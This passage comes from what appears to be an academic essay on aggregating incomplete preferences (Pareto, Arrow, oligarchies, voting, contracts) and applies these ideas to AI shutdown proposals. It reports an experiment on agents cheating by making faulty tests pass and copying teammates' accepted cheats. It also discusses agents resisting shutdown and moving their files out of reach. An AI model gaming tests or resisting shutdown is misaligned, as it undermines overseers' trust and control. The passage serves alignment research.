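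Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, shows that overlap is not enough when plausibility comes in degrees. Each distribution p has a penalty c(p), which is zero for the most plausible distributions and larger for less plausible ones. The agent weakly prefers X to Y if Eₚ[u(X)] + c(p) ≥ Eₚ[u(Y)] for every p, so an implausible distribution can block the preference only if it gives X a much lower expected utility than Y.

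With preferences like these, the group must ignore somebody to satisfy Pareto unless all the members share a most plausible distribution. If France thought 44% the most plausible figure and Britain 46%, the Commission would have to ignore one of them, however similar their views were otherwise. Real people may well have graded beliefs. In the experiment in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, about half the subjects behaved consistently with this version of Bewley's model. Such preferences can be intransitive, which is awkward for a group that has to justify its decisions, but Nakamura gets the same result when the group's own preferences are transitive.

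### Ann and Bob

Pareto at least lets every member count when their beliefs overlap in Bewley's original sense. Kurata and Nakamura's example shows that Pareto* does not.

Bob is a politician whose ideology is the opposite of Ann's. The reform gives him −70 in state A and 30 in state B, so it is worth 30 − 100p to him. Like Ann, he thinks p could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8 and values the status quo at 0.

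| Probability of state A | Reform's value to Ann | Reform's value to Bob | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −50 | 10 | −20 |
| 0.5 | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| 0.8 | 10 | −50 | −20 |

Ann rates the reform above the status quo when p is more than 0.7, and Bob does when p is less than 0.3. Each considers some values in their own range plausible, so neither weakly prefers the status quo, and Pareto* requires that the group not weakly prefer it either. But if the group weights Ann and Bob equally, the reform is worth −20 whatever the probability of state A, so the group prefers the status quo and violates Pareto*. It also violates Pareto Incomparability, because Ann and Bob both have a gap here.

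Unequal weights do not solve the problem. Suppose Ann has a weight of 0.8 and Bob 0.2. We can find another reform with payoffs to Bob four times as large, −280 and 120. Bob still rates it above the status quo at p = 0.2, where it is worth 40 to him, but the weighted sum is −32 in both states. We can construct such a reform for any two positive weights.

The problem remains even if Ann and Bob are almost sure of the odds. Suppose both think that p is between 0.49 and 0.51, and a reform gives Ann 49.5 in state A and −50.5 in state B, with Bob's payoffs reversed. The reform is worth 0.5 to Ann at p = 0.51 and 0.5 to Bob at p = 0.49, but their average payoff is −0.5 in both states.

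Kurata and Nakamura's Theorem 1 generalises this. It assumes, as Danan and colleagues do, that for each member there are outcomes that matter only to that member. Pareto* then holds if and only if the group's utility function is a weighted sum of its members' and one of the following is true:

- Only one member has positive weight, and the group's set of beliefs includes all of that member's beliefs.
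- Every member with positive weight holds the same single, precise belief, and the group's set includes it.

Ann and Bob share a set of beliefs but not a single precise one, so the group must ignore the tastes of one of them. If it follows Ann and uses all her beliefs, it has a gap between the reform and the status quo, as Pareto* requires. It may also add further beliefs to its set, so it can take account of a member's beliefs while ignoring that member's tastes. If the group must also satisfy Pareto, it can no longer add beliefs. Its set must be exactly that of the member it follows or, where members share a single precise belief, only that belief.

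A single precise belief avoids the conflict because, if every member rates the reform above the status quo under that belief, any weighted sum of their utilities is also higher for the reform. Ann and Bob agree only because they use different beliefs.

For gaps in values, by contrast, members who all have the same utility set can form a group that has it too, as Kurata and Nakamura later proved. The results differ because a group with a utility set can add Ann's value for the reform at p = 0.8 to Bob's at p = 0.2, whereas a group with Bewley preferences must value everybody's payoffs under the same belief. Ann's and Bob's values add up to 10 + 10 = 20, so the group with a utility set has a function that favours the reform. If we dropped the same-belief requirement, a group with Bewley preferences could include every such sum in its set, satisfy Pareto* and keep the gap. But it would then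 treat the reform as a serious option because of a calculation that assumes two different probabilities for the same event.

### Spurious unanimity and common tastes

It is doubtful whether the group should keep this gap. The reform takes 70 from one politician and gives 30 to the other, whichever state occurs. Ann and Bob can both see merit in the reform only because each can imagine being the one who gains.

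In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) objected to respecting this kind of spurious unanimity. An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident. In the usual cases, people differ in both their beliefs and their tastes. But people with the same set of beliefs can also agree spuriously, as Ann and Bob do, by relying on different beliefs within it.

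Danan and colleagues had already proposed fixing Pareto by applying it only when all members have the same tastes over every outcome the options could produce. Kurata and Nakamura restrict Pareto* in the same way. Under common-taste Pareto*, if the members have the same tastes over the possible outcomes and none of them weakly prefers X to Y, the group must not weakly prefer X to Y.

Under this version, the group no longer has to ignore any member. It requires only one pair of outcomes that all members rank in the same strict order. By Kurata and Nakamura's Theorem 2, it holds if and only if the group's utility function is a weighted sum of its members' utility functions and, for every way of choosing one belief from each member, the group's set of beliefs contains some weighted average of those chosen. Common-taste Pareto, by contrast, limits the group to weighted averages of its members'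 beliefs. The conditions apply to the climate policy as follows.

| Condition | Probabilities the Commission uses |
|---|---|
| Pareto, with both governments counted | some or all of 40% to 50%, and no others |
| Common-taste Pareto | any range within 10% to 60% |
| Common-taste Pareto* | any range that includes all of 40% to 50% |
| Both common-taste conditions | any range within 10% to 60% that includes all of 40% to 50% |

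Full Pareto* has no row because no range would satisfy it while both governments counted.

When members' beliefs do not overlap, common-taste Pareto* requires less. In a second example from Kurata and Nakamura, the reform gives both Ann and Bob 30 in state A and −70 in state B. Ann now thinks that p is between 0.6 and 0.8, and Bob thinks it is between 0.2 and 0.3. Neither weakly prefers the reform, since Ann is unsure and Bob is against it. Common-taste Pareto would still allow the group to believe that p is exactly 0.8 and adopt the reform. Common-taste Pareto* rules this out because it requires the group's set to contain at least one value between 0.3 and 0.6, and the reform looks worse than the status quo at every value in that range.

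The weaker principle mainly recovers the result for identical members. If all the members have the same set of beliefs, the two common-taste conditions together give the group that set. Ann and Bob's group can then weight them equally and use every p from 0.2 to 0.8. A policy that gives each of them 30 in state A and −30 in state B could be worth anything from −18 to 18, so the group has a gap, as they do. The group prefers the status quo to the original reform.

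People whose tastes differ slightly can still agree for good reasons, so requiring identical tastes might seem too strict. Kurata and Nakamura also consider a test in which members imagine exchanging beliefs. If each member can pick one plausible belief so that every member would rate Y above X under every belief picked, the group must not weakly prefer X to Y. Ann and Bob fail this test on the original reform because Ann needs p to be above 0.7 and Bob needs it to be below 0.3. The test allows small differences in taste but places exactly the same requirements on the group's utility function and beliefs as common-taste Pareto*.

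A group that keeps its gaps still has to choose. Danan and colleagues show how it can complete its preferences by giving each option a value between its lowest and highest expected utility, depending on how cautious the group wants to be. The most cautious group would value the policy whose expected utility ranges from −18 to 18 at −18 and reject it, and the least cautious would value it at 18 and adopt it. Either way, the final ranking has no gaps, so common-taste Pareto* can hold only for the preferences the group has before it completes them.

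### Which safety proposals the result affects

Thornley's proposal relies on a gap in values, so the impossibility result does not apply to it directly. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes the related point that such an agent would not need to be uncertain about its objective. This is an advantage for shutdown, because an agent that had a gap between earlier and later shutdown only because it was unsure which was better could lose the gap by learning more. A shutdown request would be relevant evidence, as Thorstad argues, but so would anything that convinced the agent its work was valuable.

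The result could still cause trouble for a group of POST agents, because they may have complete values over runs of the same length and yet be unsure what their actions will lead to. Their gaps between same-length options would then be of Bewley's type. If a developer imposed Pareto* on all the group's choices to preserve the gaps about shutdown, the developer could be forced to consider only one agent's tastes when comparing options of the same length. It would be safer to apply Pareto* only to runs whose contents are known and to use the common-taste version for uncertain options.

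Uncertainty plays a much larger part in proposals for an AI that defers to a human because it does not know exactly what the human wants. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this as an assistance game. A robot can carry out a plan, do nothing, or defer to a human, who then allows the plan or switches the robot off. The robot's payoff is the human's utility, which it must infer from her choices.

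Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that its plan is worth 6 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −4. Carrying out the plan is worth 2 on average. If the human always decides correctly, deferring to her is worth 3.6, because she will block the plan when it is bad. If she decides wrongly a fifth of the time, deferring is worth 2.56, and it is better than acting until her error rate reaches about 31%. But a robot that was certain the plan was worth 6 would expect only 4.8 from deferring to the same person, so it would not defer.

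In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon prove a general version of this result for a robot that learns from stated preferences. When the human sometimes makes mistakes, the robot will defer only if it is uncertain about her utility. In 1,000 simulated games, a robot that used only its best estimate of her utility never deferred. *The Veto Variable* points out that deference weakens if the robot is overconfident or the human irrational.

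Benavoli and colleagues then allow the human to have preference gaps. In one of their examples, she has two utility functions. One option scores 9.1 and 8.88 on them and another scores 9.47 and 3.05, so she has a gap between the two. She prefers both to a third option, which scores 7.25 and 1.79. Developers who collect preference data usually make people pick a winner. If she has to pick and weighs her two utility functions a little differently each time, she will sometimes reverse her choice, and the robot will treat the reversals as errors. If it is also certain of its estimate of what she wants, it will never defer to her. Letting people report their gaps removes this problem, and deferring to a rational human is then never worse than the alternatives.

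In this proposal, the human's preferences have gaps because her values compete. The robot is uncertain about what she wants, but it represents that uncertainty with a single precise probability distribution, so the uncertainty does not create gaps of Bewley's type. Benavoli and colleagues defend this choice against the criticism that an AI should use sets of probabilities, arguing that a learner with precise probabilities can still learn that someone's preferences are incomplete.

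A robot that did use a set of probabilities would sometimes have a gap between deferring and acting. In the example where the human errs a fifth of the time, suppose the robot thought its plan's chance of being good could be anything from 50% to 90%. Deferring is worth more than acting at 50% (2 versus 1), but acting is worth more at 90% (5 versus 4.24). Under Bewley's inertia assumption, the robot would defer if designers made deferring its status quo. If the human never made mistakes, there would be no gap, because deferring would be at least as good as acting under every belief.

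Kurata and Nakamura's result would matter more for an assistant that served several people. Benavoli and colleagues' robot learns how much a person values each act as a whole, without separating her beliefs from her tastes, so it may not be able to tell whether a gap comes from competing values or from uncertainty about the facts. With one person, this may make little difference. With Ann and Bob, the robot would see that neither could rank the reform against the status quo, but would not know whether their agreement was spurious. Benavoli and colleagues leave games with several people to future work.

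They also don't use a preference gap to solve the shutdown problem. They note that a long enough list of tasks can outweigh a fixed bonus for following a shutdown instruction, so they rank following the instruction above all tasks. The value of the tasks then matters only when the robot chooses between equally obedient options. This gives the robot a firm preference for shutting down when told to.

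In their model, however, the human gives the instruction before the robot acts. A robot that could influence the instruction might still cause trouble, because obeying an order to shut down and obeying an order to continue count equally, which is a tie rather than a preference gap. If the robot compared the two situations by the same rule, the value of its tasks would decide which order it tried to bring about.

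## Rankings, vetoes and votes

The groups discussed so far combine utilities, which measure how much better one option is than another. A group can instead combine only rankings. Each agent reports which of two plans it prefers, if either, and a rule turns the reports into a ranking for the group, so nobody has to compare one agent's gain with another's loss. But around 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that such rules face a severe limit. Whether a group can escape it depends on whether the group is allowed to have preference gaps.

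### Arrow's theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet discovered the paradox of voting in 1785, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014). Suppose three agents rank three plans. One ranks them A, B, C from best to worst, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Majority voting on each pair therefore produces a cycle with no best plan.

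Arrow asked whether any other rule would do better. He assumed that the members' own rankings are complete and transitive, possibly with ties, and set five conditions:

- **Unrestricted domain:** The rule works for every possible combination of members' rankings.
- **Social ordering:** The group's ranking is always complete and transitive.
- **Weak Pareto:** If every member strictly prefers X to Y, so does the group.
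- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** How the group ranks X and Y depends only on how the members rank X and Y.
- **Non-dictatorship:** There is no member whose strict preferences the group always shares.

No rule meets all five conditions when a finite group of two or more members has at least three options. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) presents the theorem as a description of dictatorship, since dictatorships are the only rules that satisfy the Pareto and independence conditions.

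The theorem does not apply when there are only two options, because a majority vote between two options cannot produce a cycle. This exception is little help with preference gaps, because telling a gap from a tie requires at least three options: the original two and an improved version of one of them.

### The unanimity rule

Arrow's social ordering condition rules out gaps in the group's preferences. If we allow gaps, the unanimity rule satisfies all his other conditions. Under this rule, the group weakly prefers X to Y if and only if every member does.

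The group's ranking is then transitive because each member's is. If everyone weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, everyone weakly prefers X to Z. In the voting paradox, the three agents never all agree about a pair, so the group has a gap between every two plans instead of a cycle. No member is a dictator, because any other member can leave a pair unranked by disagreeing. Pini, Rossi and colleagues (2009), in *Aggregating Partially Ordered Preferences*, point out that the rule works just as well when the members themselves have gaps. It is the same as the rule for utility sets, with members in place of utility functions.

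Under the unanimity rule, any one member's gap becomes the group's. If a member has a gap between X and Y, that member doesn't weakly prefer either one to the other, so the group doesn't either. Suppose the paperclip agent with c between −2 and 2 joins a thousand complete agents with c = 1.5. All four gaps between short and long runs survive, and adding more complete agents wouldn't close them. When a group combined utilities with fixed weights, complete members could close such gaps by outweighing the agent that had them. The group also keeps its preferences for s2 over s1 and l2 over l1, because every member has them.

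The cost is that the group may have very few preferences. Suppose five members have strict rankings, each drawn at random and independently of the others. Each member is equally likely to prefer X to Y or Y to X, so the chance that all five agree is

2 × (1/2)⁵ = 1/16

With ten options there are 45 pairs, and a group of five would rank about three of them on average. With ten members, the chance of ranking any given pair falls to 1/512. Gaps reduce the chance further. If each member of the group of five had a 20% chance of a gap on a given pair, the group would rank that pair only about 2% of the time.

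Agents built for the same work would agree far more often than this. If they all have the same preferences, the unanimity rule gives the group exactly those preferences. The group loses the most preferences when its members' preferences differ widely. A single agent that disliked paperclips would stop the group from preferring s2 to s1, and the group would keep its preference gaps about shutdown but lose its reason to do any work.

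### Oligarchies

A developer might hope for a rule that ranks more pairs than the unanimity rule without creating a dictator. Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, showed that there is not much choice. Weymark kept unrestricted domain, weak Pareto and independence, with a finite number of members who have complete rankings of at least three options. The group's ranking had to be transitive, and every option had to be weakly preferred to itself, but gaps were allowed. Any such rule creates exactly one oligarchy, a set of members with two powers:

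- If all the oligarchs strictly prefer X to Y, so does the group.
- If even one oligarch strictly prefers X to Y, the group does not weakly prefer Y to X.

When two oligarchs disagree about a pair, the group has a preference gap. A dictator is an oligarchy of one, and the unanimity rule makes everyone an oligarch. Weymark also proved that the unanimity rule is the only remaining rule if all members must be treated alike and a stronger Pareto condition must hold. Under that condition, the group must weakly prefer X to Y whenever every member does, and strictly prefer X if at least one member does.

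The group ranks fewer pairs when more people share power. In the example with five random rankings, one oligarch ranks every pair, two agree on half of them, three on a quarter, four on an eighth and five on a sixteenth.

Weymark compares this result with an older theorem by Allan Gibbard, which requires the group's ranking to be complete but only its strict preferences to be transitive. In Gibbard's theorem, the group is indifferent when oligarchs disagree. If one oligarch prefers X to Y and another prefers Y to X, the second may well still prefer Y after X is slightly improved. The group would then still be "indifferent", which is a preference gap by the small-improvement test, so the two results differ less than they seem to.

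Since Weymark's members have no gaps, the theorem cannot tell us whose gaps a group keeps. Endriss and Grandi (2016), in *Graph Aggregation*, fill this hole. They treat a ranking as a graph with an arrow, or edge, from X to Y whenever X is weakly preferred to Y. The members' rankings and the group's are all preorders, which are transitive rankings that may have gaps and in which every option is weakly preferred to itself. For at least three options, they prove that a rule meets the following conditions if and only if it is an oligarchy:

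- **Unanimity:** If every member weakly prefers X to Y, so does the group.
- **Groundedness:** If no member weakly prefers X to Y, neither does the group.
- **Independence of irrelevant edges:** Whether the group weakly prefers X to Y depends only on which members weakly prefer X to Y.

Unanimity and groundedness are the Pareto and Pareto* conditions applied to rankings instead of lotteries. In this theorem, an oligarchy is a rule under which the group weakly prefers X to Y exactly when every oligarch does.

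Because of independence, each pair of options X and Y has a list of winning coalitions, whose support is enough to make the group weakly prefer X to Y. Transitivity makes this list the same for every pair of different options. Suppose that C and D are both winning coalitions. Let exactly the members of C weakly prefer X to Y, exactly the members of D weakly prefer Y to Z, and only those in both weakly prefer X to Z. The group weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, so it must weakly prefer X to Z. The overlap of C and D is therefore also a winning coalition. If we keep taking overlaps, we arrive at a smallest winning coalition, which cannot be empty because of groundedness, and its members are the oligarchs.

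Complete rankings lead to dictatorship by the same argument. Suppose there are two or more oligarchs, and some prefer X to Y while the rest prefer Y to X. A group without gaps has to weakly prefer one option, so one camp could win without the other. But then the original oligarchy was not the smallest winning coalition, which is a contradiction, so the oligarchy can have only one member.

### Whose gaps survive

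Under Endriss and Grandi's conditions, an oligarch's gap always becomes the group's, so a gap that all members share survives. But if the oligarchs agree about a pair, the other members' gaps have no effect.

Suppose a team consists of the usual paperclip agent, which has preference gaps, and two complete agents with c = 1.5 and c = 2. If the paperclip agent is one of the oligarchs, all four gaps survive. If the two complete agents are the only oligarchs, the group prefers both long runs to both short ones. A developer who wants the team to keep its gaps about shutdown therefore needs at least one oligarch that has them.

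Pini and colleagues distinguish three kinds of dictator. A strong dictator's whole ranking becomes the group's, including its gaps. An ordinary dictator's strict preferences become the group's, but the group may or may not share the dictator's gaps. A weak dictator can only prevent the group from reversing the dictator's preferences. If a weak dictator prefers X to Y, the group either prefers X to Y or has a gap between them.

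A group with an ordinary dictator can have none of the dictator's preference gaps. Suppose the paperclip agent is the dictator, and an agent with c = 1.5 decides whenever the dictator cannot rank a pair. The group then has the second agent's complete ranking, and it prefers long runs to short ones without overriding the dictator. This works because the two agents agree about runs of equal length. If the dictator preferred X to Y but could not rank either against Z, and the second agent preferred Y to Z and Z to X, the group's preferences would form a cycle. A rule could therefore fill gaps this way if it were written for one particular team, but not if it had to work for every team.

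### Requiring a best option

A group may need only a best option to act, even if its ranking has gaps lower down. Pini and colleagues studied groups of this kind. Their theorem assumes at least two members and at least three options. The members' rankings may have any gaps. The group's ranking may have gaps too, but either all the options that nothing beats must be tied with one another, or all the options that beat nothing must be. If the rule for combining the members' rankings also satisfies weak Pareto and independence of irrelevant alternatives, at least one member must be a weak dictator.

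This conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the unanimity rule makes every member a weak dictator. Endriss and Grandi prove a stronger result under stronger conditions. They assume that every member's ranking, and the group's, is a preorder with a top option (weakly preferred to all the others) or a bottom option (to which all the others are weakly preferred). With three or more options, any rule that satisfies unanimity, groundedness and independence of irrelevant edges must then copy the entire ranking of one member, the dictator, so the group has preference gaps exactly where the dictator does.

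The unanimity rule fails here because members can disagree about every pair of options. If one member ranks three options X, Y, Z and another ranks them Z, Y, X, the group has neither a top nor a bottom. Endriss and Grandi note that much weaker demands also lead to dictatorship, even the demand that the group rank some pair of options whenever each member ranks at least one pair.

The conflict is more direct when all the members satisfy POST. A POST agent has no top option among runs of different lengths, because it would have to weakly prefer that option to runs of other lengths. A group with a top option among such runs must therefore weakly prefer one run to another of a different length. No member has that preference, so the group violates groundedness. A developer who requires the group always to have a best run is requiring it to have preferences where its members have gaps.

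Endriss and Grandi discuss another requirement, from a 1991 paper by Doyle and Wellman. If at least one member ranks a pair, the group must rank it too, in either direction. Combined with Endriss and Grandi's three conditions, this again forces a dictatorship. Even a dictatorship fails the requirement if the dictator has a gap where another member has a preference. The requirement is also a bad one for shutdown, since a single agent with a preference about run length would force the group to have one even if all its teammates had gaps.

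### Counting gaps as votes against

We can get further by giving up unrestricted domain. Pini and colleagues define a majority rule in which the group prefers X to Y only if the members who prefer X outnumber those who prefer Y and those who have a gap combined. If neither option passes this test, the group has a gap. Suppose a team has 101 agents, of whom 60 have a gap between s1 and l1, and 41 prefer l1. The group has a gap under this rule. If the rule ignored the agents with gaps, l1 would win by 41 votes to none.

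This rule can fail to produce a transitive ranking, but Pini and colleagues prove that it always produces one if the members' rankings are strict and every set of three options meets a condition. Each set must contain an option that no member ranks first among the three, or one that no member ranks second, or one that no member ranks last, and this must hold however we fill the members' gaps.

Paperclip agents with only two run lengths always meet this condition, because any three of the four runs include two of the same length. All the agents prefer the one with more paperclips, so none can rank the one with fewer first. The rule therefore gives such a team a transitive ranking with no weak dictator, and a gap survives as long as at least half the team has it. This is a reasonable compromise between letting one agent block everything and letting a few opinionated agents decide. But the guarantee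 can fail with three or more run lengths, because complete agents could then rank three runs of different lengths in the pattern of the voting paradox.

### Acting despite a gap

A group with a preference gap may still have to act. Suppose, as in Thornley's example, that a neutral agent prefers to allow shutdown and a complete agent with c = 1.5 prefers to resist it. Under the unanimity rule, the group has a gap between the two actions. It could keep to a default, draw lots or take a vote.

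Under the veto rule, the group leaves its default option only if no member objects. This is safe if the default is to allow shutdown, because the neutral agent will object to resisting. But if the default already involves resistance, perhaps because an earlier version of the group moved its files out of reach, the complete agent can block any change. Since the rule protects whatever the default is, developers would have to choose the default themselves. Members with vetoes may also make contracts that remove the preference gaps their vetoes would otherwise preserve.

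Drawing lots works well when a group is choosing between runs, because a coin toss between s1 and l1 reproduces the way a single POST agent chooses. It works badly for choosing between actions, since a coin toss between allowing and resisting shutdown would make the group resist half the time.

The group could instead draw lots to choose which member decides. With nine neutral agents and one complete agent, it would then resist a tenth of the time, and with ten neutral agents it would never resist. Drawing lots preserves anything the members all have in common. Endriss and Grandi make a similar point about rules that always return some member's ranking, though not always the same member's. Because the group's ranking is a copy of a member's, it keeps a large class of properties that all the members' rankings share, including POST.

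### Majority votes between runs

Voting can turn slight leanings into something that looks like a firm preference. Suppose every agent in a team has a gap between a shorter run and a longer one, and each independently picks the longer run with probability 0.55. Each agent still chooses stochastically, so it lacks a preference under Thornley's behavioural definition. For an odd number of agents n, the probability that a majority picks the longer run is

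Σ C(n, k) × 0.55ᵏ × 0.45ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where k runs from (n + 1)/2 to n, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k agents out of n. The table also gives the group's neutrality score, which would be 1 if it chose each length half the time.

| Agents voting | Chance that the longer run wins | Neutrality score of the group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 0.99 |
| 11 | 63% | 0.95 |
| 101 | 84% | 0.63 |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.01 |

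A group of 1,001 agents behaves almost exactly as if it preferred the longer run, although none of its members does. Improving the shorter run may not change this. If each agent still picks the longer run with probability 0.55 after the improvement, as an agent with a preference gap might, the group will almost always reject the improved run.

More training would have to be extremely precise to keep a majority vote from becoming predictable. For the longer run to win between 45% and 55% of the time among 1,001 agents, each agent's probability of choosing it must be within about 0.002 of one half. The DReST-trained Qwen model chose the longer run with an average probability of 0.487. If every agent had that probability, the longer run would win about 21% of the time with 1,001 agents and less than 1% of the time with 10,001. Predictably choosing early shutdown is also a problem, because an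 agent should not try to cause its own shutdown.

If a randomly chosen agent decides instead, the group picks the longer run with probability 0.55 however large it is.

Copies of one model might not vote independently. If they all use the same random numbers, they all cast the same vote, and the group picks the longer run 55% of the time, no more often than a single copy would. If they share random numbers half the time and vote independently otherwise, a group of 1,001 picks the longer run about 77% of the time.

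Copies can also share leanings that vary from prompt to prompt. Suppose each copy picks the longer run with probability 0.65 on half of all prompts and 0.45 on the other half, which still averages 0.55. A group of 1,001 would choose the longer run almost always on the first half and almost never on the second. Across all prompts, it would choose each length about half the time and get a nearly perfect neutrality score, even though its choice on each prompt was predictable. Researchers who test a group should therefore repeat the same prompt many times before averaging over different ones.

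The same effect can be useful when agents vote on actions. Perfectly neutral agents would all vote against accepting a loss to delay shutdown. The trained Qwen model still interfered some of the time, but interfering was its most likely choice on less than 1% of prompts, so a large group of copies voting independently would interfere on few prompts beyond those. A developer could therefore let agents vote on whether to accept a loss for a later shutdown, but use a random decider to choose between runs of different lengths.

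### Agents that see each other's choices

These calculations assume that an agent behaves the same way in a team as it does alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gives strong evidence against relying on that assumption. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents to test whether cheating spreads among them.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade tricks to get around the tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. Agents in teams could also open a shared record of their teammates' submitted code, usually labeled to show whether the system had accepted it.

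Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6-luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. In teams of 4 and 16, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When the instructions included that sentence, 30 of 68 single agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and instructions without the sentence. Once the record showed an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

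Other models reacted differently. With a single accepted cheat in the record, GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6-terra's rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid warns that the ranking of the models may depend on the setting, because Hu and colleagues found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

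Rejecting a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats also cheated. In another experiment, adding a note to the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. Warnings from honest agents kept the share of cheaters at 12% after three rounds. If choices of run length spread similarly, the votes in a large team would be far from independent, and a few early choices could sway the rest.

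Vaid did not test preference gaps or shutdown. All the tasks were programming problems, and most of the experiments began with a planted cheat. Vaid suggests that agents may copy an accepted cheat because they take it as permission, or simply because it shows them a method that works. Only the first explanation carries over easily to gaps, since an agent doesn't need to be shown how to pick a longer run. A gap might be easier to sway, however, because an agent with a gap can follow its teammates without breaking an explicit rule, as a cheating agent must.

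Researchers could find out by giving DReST-trained agents a record of the run lengths their teammates chose, with some choices labelled as accepted, and comparing them with the same agents working alone. They should also check how long any change lasts. In Vaid's experiments, agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem 70% of the time if they stayed in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The models' parameters never changed, so most of the effect disappeared with the conversation. If a team eroded a gap in the same way, the gap might return in a fresh copy of the agent, unless developers had trained that copy on the team's conversations.

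## Why members of a group may agree to fill its gaps

When every member of a group has a veto, the group has a preference gap wherever its members disagree. The members may gain by giving up some of their vetoes, and deals to do so can leave the group with complete preferences. The argument for expecting such deals starts from the ways an agent with preference gaps can lose out in a series of trades.

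### Money pumps

A money pump is a series of trades that leaves an agent with something worse than it could have had, even though no single trade went against its preferences. The standard example is an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and pays a little for each trade around the cycle.

Agents with gaps can end up worse off even without cyclic preferences. Suppose the paperclip agent is about to carry out s2, the short run with one more paperclip than s1. It has a gap between s2 and the long run l1, so it may switch to l1 if offered the chance. It also has a gap between l1 and s1, so it may then switch to s1, losing a paperclip overall. If it tosses a coin over each switch, it makes both switches a quarter of the time. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, calls this kind of money pump non-forcing, because the agent's preferences permit the loss but do not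 compel it.

The agent can protect itself by switching only to runs that it prefers to its current one, as Bewley's inertia assumption and the veto rule both require. It will then never leave s2. But suppose it starts with s1 and could switch first to l1 and then to s2. It refuses l1, so it ends up with s1 when it could have had s2.

### The contract argument

In an early post, John Wentworth argued that refusing trades in this way was harmless, and that a market of traders could have gaps indefinitely without being exploitable. Nate Soares, the first author of *Corrigibility*, disagreed, and Wentworth changed his mind. Wentworth and Lorell set out Soares's argument in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), after reading an early version of Thornley's shutdown proposal. They claim that members with vetoes can gain by signing contracts that complete the group's preferences, and that this is a problem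 for any safety scheme that relies on gaps.

Their example is two people choosing a pizza. With the toppings renamed and 1 taken off every number, the part that matters is this:

| | x− | x+ | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to Member 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Value to Member 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Both members prefer x+ to x−, but they disagree about how y compares with them, so the group has a gap between y and each of x+ and x−. The paperclip runs fit this pattern if x− is s1, x+ is s2, y is l1, Member 1's utility function has c = −1 and Member 2's has c = 2.

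Suppose the group starts with x− or y, each with probability 0.5. It will get an offer to swap x− for y, then an offer to swap y for x+. Under the veto rule, the group keeps whatever it started with, because Member 1 vetoes swapping x− for y and Member 2 vetoes swapping y for x+.

Before they know where the group will start, the members could sign a contract under which the group always agrees to swap x− for y, and a coin tossed in advance determines whether it agrees to swap y for x+. After the first swap the group is certain to have y, and it then has a one-half chance of moving to x+.

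| | Chance of x− | Chance of x+ | Chance of y | Expected value to Member 1 | Expected value to Member 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto rule | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Contract | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

The chance of y stays the same and all the probability on x− moves to x+, which both members prefer.

Whichever way the coin lands, the group ends up with a completion, since its ranking has no gaps and keeps the one preference that the members share. The group takes y over x− in both cases. If the coin lands heads, it also takes x+ over y, so it ranks the options x+, y, x−. If the coin lands tails, it keeps y when offered x+, so it ranks them y, x+, x−.

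In the paperclip runs, c is the value of everything that a long run adds to the matching short run, including the paperclips made in the second step. If the coin lands heads, the group's c is between 0 and 1, such as the 0.5 that comes from weighting the members equally. If it lands tails, the group's c is above 1, such as Member 2's own value of 2. Both values are positive, so the group prefers the long run l1 to the short run s1 however the coin lands. In Thornley's example, allowing shutdown is worth 1 + 0.1c and resisting it is worth 0.9c, so a group with c = 0.5 allows shutdown (1.05 against 0.45) and a group with c = 2 resists it (1.8 against 1.2).

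The coin keeps the deal fair. If the group always accepted both swaps, it would be certain to end with x+. That is worth 2 to Member 1 but only 1 to Member 2, who would gain nothing by signing. If the group started with y 80% of the time, Member 2 would lose, going from 1.6 to 1. The members can avoid this loss by accepting x+ for y only a fifth of the time. In general, if the group starts with x− with probability a and accepts x+ with the same probability, the chance of y does not change and each member gains a.

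Wentworth and Lorell generalise this to any three options where the group prefers B to A and has no preference between C and either of them. The chance of C rises smoothly as the group becomes more willing to trade A for C, and falls smoothly as it becomes more willing to trade C for B. Some combination of these changes must therefore leave the chance of C unchanged while moving probability from A to B. The condition on A, B and C is the small-improvement test, so the argument applies to every preference gap but not to ties. They conclude that the members will keep signing contracts until the group has no gaps left.

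### What the contracts depend on

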